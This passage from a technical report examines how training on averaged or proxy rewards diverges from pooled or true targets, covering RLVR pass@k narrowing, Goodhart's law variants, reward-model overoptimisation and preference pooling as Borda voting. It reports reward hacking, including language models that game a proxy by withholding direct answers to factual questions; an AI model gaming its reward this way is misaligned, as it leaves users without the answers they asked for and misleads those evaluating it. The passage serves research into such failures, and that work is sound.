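Another Qwen2.5-7B model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition at least once before training and 19 afterwards, all of them among the original 23. Because lucky guesses could inflate such counts, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems and found valid solutions to most of them. Coding tests, which are hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

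A large loss in pass@256 can barely show in mean reward. If the success rate on a problem falls from 2% to 0.1%, its mean reward drops by 1.9 percentage points, but its pass@256 drops from 99% to 23%. Gains on easier problems can easily outweigh that drop in the overall mean. Rarely solved problems also contribute little to GRPO training. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response, and those groups provide no training signal.

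The narrowing is slower and less general than the headline claim suggests. Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, by which time pass@256 had fallen by less than one percentage point. Yue and colleagues also trained with five other algorithms, and three of the resulting models had a pass@256 between 69.2% and 69.7%, level with or slightly above the original model.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute diversity collapse to training too long on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%, so more training on the problem can't raise it. Between the 5th and 20th epochs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

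They also found that the trained model solved some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but failed a larger number that it had previously solved. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a problem with a 0.2% success rate has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. In a more direct test, they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which makes the sampled wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 then rose above the original model's on the harder benchmarks.

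The BBG method estimates each problem's pass@k weight from its eight attempts and skips problems whose weight is very small. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 was 78.5% before training, 68.7% after a standard policy-gradient method and 78.5% after BBG. Pass@1 was 28.5% before training, 39.6% after GRPO and 37.1% after BBG. BBG also gives less weight to correct responses. With this change but without the skipping, pass@256 was 74.6%, so the change accounts for part of the benefit.

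### Whether the loss is unavoidable

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss elsewhere. Liu assumes that training changes only how often the language model uses each of a fixed set of strategies. Suppose one strategy solves 70% of problems, another solves the other 30%, and the model picks each with equal probability. Every problem then has a success rate of one half, so the mean reward is 0.5 and pass@8 is 0.996. Always using the more successful strategy raises the mean reward to 0.7 but lowers pass@8 to 0.7.

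The theorem is correct, but its assumptions are strong. Each strategy must be the only way to solve some problems, and the model must use the same mix of strategies on every problem. A real model can learn which strategy suits which problem, or carry out a strategy more accurately, and either could raise both scores. Liu also proves that the loss can't occur if each problem has a separate policy.

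Several experiments found no narrowing. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting models at large $k$, but the two with 7 billion did not. One of the larger models stayed ahead at every $k$ up to 128, and the other gained 3.7 points on pass@1 and ended level with its starting model. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model that writes formal specifications for programs reached 96.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 85.7% for its starting model with 256 attempts. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved.

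Yue and colleagues suggested that models might learn more from tasks with many rounds of interaction, and later results support this. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as $k$ grew, across three training algorithms and several models. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a net gain of four solvable problems on tasks that require one search to build on another, but no gain on pure reasoning. That study used one 7-billion-parameter model and only 200 training problems.

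A possible reason is that small improvements multiply over many steps, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task in 0.1% of attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task in 35% of attempts, so a model can start to complete long tasks by practising skills it already has. Outside help can also widen the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gives small hints on problems the model can't solve, so that some attempts succeed and training can reinforce them.

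A model that doesn't lose problems may still gain few. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and maths. When response length was tightly limited, most of the change in pass@1 came from whether the model finished within the limit. With enough room, the trained models were mainly more reliable on problems the starting models could sometimes solve. Problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points, after subtracting the reverse cases. A model can fail eight times on a problem it occasionally solves, so new abilities probably contributed even less.

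These studies suggest that training on mean reward does not ensure that a model can still solve problems it rarely solved before, and that long training on a narrow set of maths problems can remove that ability. Neither the arithmetic nor the experiments show that this loss is inevitable. The models tested have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

### Worst-group accuracy

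Some tasks judge a classifier by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the subgroup it handles worst. Suppose 95% of the data belong to one group and 5% to another. A model with accuracies of 98% and 40% on these groups has a higher overall accuracy than one with 93% and 85% (95.1% against 92.6%), but a much lower worst-group accuracy. As with pass@k, a model at least as good in every group can't score lower on either measure, so the measures conflict only when one model is better in some groups and worse in others. The usual remedy is group distributionally robust optimisation. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) explains that this method minimises the loss under the least favourable mixture of groups, and so concentrates on the group with the highest loss. In the experiments of *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under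 Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), training on the average loss gave moderate overall accuracy but a worst-group accuracy close to zero, and the robust method only partly closed the gap. Worst-group accuracy is also hard to estimate from small batches, because the minimum of several noisy accuracies is too low on average, and a batch of 64 from the example would contain only about three members of the small group.

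## Whether the mismatch is an instance of Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". A central bank might notice that the money supply moves with inflation, but if it starts to steer the money supply, banks and borrowers adapt, and the link may fail. The law is better known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Training on an averaged score to improve a pooled one looks like a clear example, though how well it fits depends on the version of the law.

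### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, brought about by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They describe four variants:

- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest proxy also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
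- **Extremal:** optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the intervention itself breaks the link, as when someone builds so many windmills that they change the wind.
- **Adversarial:** somebody with other aims exploits the proxy. In a story from colonial India, which may be a legend, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

The regressional variant describes what happens when an engineer picks the model with the highest averaged score from many unrelated ones. The winner probably has a good pooled score, but its averaged score probably also exceeds its pooled score by more than usual. Noise of the simplest kind can't make the goal fall, however. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if the goal $G$ and the noise $N$ are independent and normally distributed, with the noise averaging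 zero, a proxy value of $m$ implies an expected goal of

$$\mathbb E[G]+\big(m-\mathbb E[G]\big)\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(N)} .$$

When the goal and the noise have equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the goal, and the goal never declines. In the 100-item example, cutting the flags from 30 to 10 raised accuracy but lowered F1 from 0.673 to 0.590, so something other than independent noise caused the drop.

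The extremal variant is closer. Going from 100 flags to 30 in that example improves both accuracy and F1, and someone who had seen only those two classifiers might expect the scores to keep rising together. They part at the next step. But the resemblance fails at the far end, because a classifier with perfect accuracy also has a perfect F1. If a share $\pi$ of the items are positive and a share $e$ of the decisions are wrong, with $e$ no larger than $\pi$, F1 must lie between

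$$\frac{2(\pi-e)}{2\pi-e}\ \text{ (every error is a miss)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2\pi}{2\pi+e}\ \text{ (every error is a false alarm)}.$$

For the tumour scans, where 4% are positive, the range narrows quickly:

| Accuracy | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible F1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Highest possible F1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1 |

The worst conflicts between the mini-batch loss and the population metric occur at moderate accuracy, and a strong enough optimiser would become accurate enough to avoid them if the data allowed it. In a typical extremal failure, by contrast, optimising the proxy further makes the outcome worse.

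The causal variant of Goodhart's law applies in part. Both scores come from the same outputs, so neither can change unless the model's behaviour changes. But training changes the denominators of precision and F1, and therefore the weights that link the averaged score to the pooled one. A smoothing constant that makes the two scores equal for the current model is wrong after the next update. Dividing by response length in reinforcement learning has a similar effect, since a model can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by writing a longer one.

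The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with its own aims, and gradient descent on a fixed loss involves no such party. But people can be that party, as when BraTS entrants deleted small tumour regions from their program's output to get perfect scores for empty outlines. If the metric had used pooled counts, these deletions would have barely raised their scores.

### The case for the name

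Write $A(\theta)$ for the averaged score, $P(\theta)$ for the pooled score and $C(\theta)=P(\theta)-A(\theta)$ for the gap, which is the covariance term from the start of the report. At a smooth maximum of the averaged score, $\nabla A=0$, so

$$\nabla P=\nabla C ,$$

and there is generally no reason for this to be zero. A small step of length $\varepsilon$ along $\nabla C$ then raises the pooled score by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ and lowers the averaged score by an amount proportional only to $\varepsilon^2$. Training therefore stops at a point where a better pooled score is available nearby at almost no cost.

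The tumour classifier illustrates the same point with whole numbers. If it flags one more scan that has an even chance of showing a tumour, its expected accuracy stays the same but its F1 rises from 0.667 to about 0.670. Optimising for accuracy therefore does not favour flagging that scan.

The pooled score may fall late in training or level off below its best value, depending on the direction from which the model approaches the optimum.

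The mismatch also clearly counts under a formal definition. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) credits Joar Skalse and colleagues with defining a proxy as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies (a policy is a model's way of choosing its outputs) in the opposite order to the true reward. Averaged F1 is hackable because it ranks some pairs of classifiers in the opposite order to pooled F1, while a loss that matches a separable metric is not. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that being unhackable is a demanding requirement, because two nontrivial rewards meet it only if they rank all policies in the same order.

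### The case against

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires optimisation to cause the collapse, but the averaging gap can arise without it. The gap's exact formula holds for every model, including one with random parameters, and the kidney-stone figures reversed although nobody was trying to maximise either average.

A weaker objection is that the mismatch involves no deception and no hidden variable. That rules out only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the causal variant can occur without uncertainty or any misunderstanding of how the proxy relates to the goal.

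In practice, it matters more that engineers can measure the target directly, because a faulty proxy is much less dangerous when they can check it against the target. After every training pass, they can compute pooled F1 on held-out data, keep the best version of the model and adjust its threshold.

It seems best to distinguish Simpson's bias from Goodhart's law. Simpson's bias is a difference between two formulas, like the difference between a mean and a median, and is not in itself an instance of Goodhart's law. Optimising one formula when the goal is to improve the other can produce a Goodhart effect, usually of the extremal kind, and monitoring the pooled score will normally reveal it.

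### Reward models and a target out of sight

Learned reward models are a harder case. Developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then train a language model to score well on the reward model. The real target is what people would think of the language model's responses, but asking them continually would cost too much.

Gao and colleagues studied the problem by building a target they could see. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges, and its "gold" scores labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The team then optimised against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence,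 a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from where it started. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it began at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve on up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed it with 60,000. They attribute the shortfall in the initial slope to regressional Goodhart and most of the later decline to extremal Goodhart, as responses move away from those the proxy learned from.

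In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising a measure merely wastes effort, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. Recent experiments have produced both outcomes.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found something close to the weak law. They trained language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, but gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. The steady average can still hide worse behavior on some questions. With one of the proxies,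 the share of plain factual questions that the models left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% in one case and from 21% to 98% in the other, typically because the models explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the strong law in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a cheap language model to check each response against a list of criteria. On a separate medical benchmark, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the cheap judge rose to 72%. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge could not explain why one score rose while the other fell, but a bias that changed with the model's style could. Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step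 reduced the fall on science to between 16 and 18 points. The two studies differ in their rewards, training methods and test questions, so it isn't clear why one found a plateau and the other a decline.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists several possible shapes for the curve, including monotonic improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. It also notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant does no harm. The effect depends on where the proxy's errors lie. Optimisation concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace over-optimisation to errors among these responses, where the proxy doesn't distinguish excellent answers from very good ones.

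More data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)} ,$$

so a larger budget brings nothing once it exceeds about $\log M$. They tested the dependence on $M$ by raising it from 600 to 300,000. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, though with the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ fitted about as well. Over that 500-fold increase, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%.

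The right formula removes the averaging mismatch completely, but more data never will. A reward model's error is different, because nobody can write down a formula for it.

### The pooled metric is a proxy too

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that even human labels can differ from what people really want. Pooled metrics have the same weakness. When the best F1 is 0.67, the weighted cost behind F1 counts a missed tumour about twice as heavily as a false alarm, and that ratio comes from the classifier's performance rather than a doctor's choice.

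Translation offers a direct test. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained translation models on BLEURT, a neural network that predicts human ratings of a translation. BLEURT scores each sentence separately, so averaging its scores causes no mismatch when the task metric is average BLEURT. For each source sentence, they generated ten candidate translations and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. They trained other models the same way, with smoothed sentence BLEU as the reward. All the models translated into English.

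| | German | Romanian | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU before | 30.21 | 34.11 | 34.20 | 28.81 |
| BLEU after training on BLEU | 30.98 | 34.47 | 35.11 | 28.92 |
| BLEU after training on BLEURT | 28.94 | 34.17 | 33.07 | 20.75 |
| BLEURT before | 0.167 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.154 |
| BLEURT after training on BLEURT | 0.195 | 0.077 | 0.155 | 0.202 |

For Japanese, BLEURT rose by 31% while BLEU fell by 8 points. If BLEU were the goal, this would be a textbook Goodhart failure.

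Human raters did not see a decline comparable to a loss of 8 BLEU points. For three of the languages, Shu and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare 50 pairs of translations for each pair of models, with three workers judging each pair. Across the three languages, the BLEURT-trained models beat the originals on coverage (how much of the meaning survives) in 23% of comparisons and lost in 17%. They won 24% and lost 22% on adequacy (the accuracy of the meaning), and won and lost 21% each on fluency. In Japanese, they did slightly worse than the originals on adequacy, winning 26% and losing 29%.

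Shu and colleagues conclude that BLEURT training improves coverage and can improve quality even as BLEU falls. The evidence for an improvement is weak. The lead on coverage is about nine translations out of roughly 150 comparisons, which chance could easily produce. The models trained on smoothed BLEU did better against the originals on adequacy, winning 26% of comparisons and losing 16%. The team also judged 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen, and rated 25 better, 10 similar and 5 worse, but the researchers made these judgements themselves. They also noticed that changing a rare surname could shift BLEURT a great deal, which a stronger optimiser might exploit.

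These results, along with Google's experiment in which BLEU rose but human ratings did not, suggest that fixing the averaging in a BLEU-based loss has limited benefit. The fix brings training closer to a score that can change by several points without people noticing.

### Pooled preferences as votes

Reward models also face a subgroup problem, because the annotators who compare responses may want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooling the annotators' comparisons is equivalent to ranking responses by a version of the Borda count, which scores each response by its average chance of winning a comparison against the others.

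The usual training method gives each option $a$ a score $\hat u_a$ and assumes that $a$ beats $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\hat u_a-\hat u_b)})$. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons that $a$ really wins. Setting the slope of the loss to zero, and ignoring a small term that keeps the scores finite, gives

$$\sum_{b\ne a}p(a,b)=\sum_{b\ne a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat u_a-\hat u_b)}} .$$

The left side is the option's Borda count, apart from constants. The right side grows with $\hat u_a$, so the option that wins most often gets the highest score.

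Suppose 60% of the annotators are specialists and 40% are general readers, and they compare three answers to a question.

| | Value to specialists | Value to general readers | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical answer | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Plain summary | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 70% |
| Vague answer | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

The technical answer has by far the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the reward model ranks the summary first, because everyone prefers the summary to the vague answer. If the vague answer were not in the data, the model would rank the technical answer first.

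No algorithm could solve this from the comparisons alone. If the technical answer were worth 3 to specialists instead of 10, its average value would be 1.8 and the summary would be the better choice, but every annotator would make the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They also show that the learned ranking matches average value when individual tastes vary around the average in the same way for every option.

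Their own example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which aids low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives the low-income minority of information they badly need.

This is not a Simpson's reversal, because if every annotator prefers one option to another, the Borda count also ranks it higher, provided that the same mix of annotators judges every pair. Without that condition, a reversal can occur. Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B, while specialists rank answers C and D above both and general readers rank them below both. If only specialists compare A with C and D, and only general readers compare B with them, A wins one of its three match-ups and B wins two. The reward model then scores B above A, even though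 everyone prefers A. As with the kidney stones, the reversal occurs because the two options were tested on different groups.

Voting also gives annotators a reason to lie, which makes the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law relevant. If the specialists in the table claimed to prefer the vague answer to the summary, the summary's share of wins would drop to 40% and the technical answer would come first.

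Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a remedy on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of the jailbreak prompts tested, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Their method predicts a range of scores for each response, and a cautious developer can use the low end of that range. Doing so with the better of two versions of the method cut the rate to 13%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

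*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) builds on the result and treats every method of learning from preferences as an implicit voting rule. It also reports an objection by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig to the comparison with elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce an enormous variety of responses, and the model changes while developers collect the data. The model's output therefore helps determine which rivals an answer is compared with, and in the example above a single weak rival was enough to change the winner.
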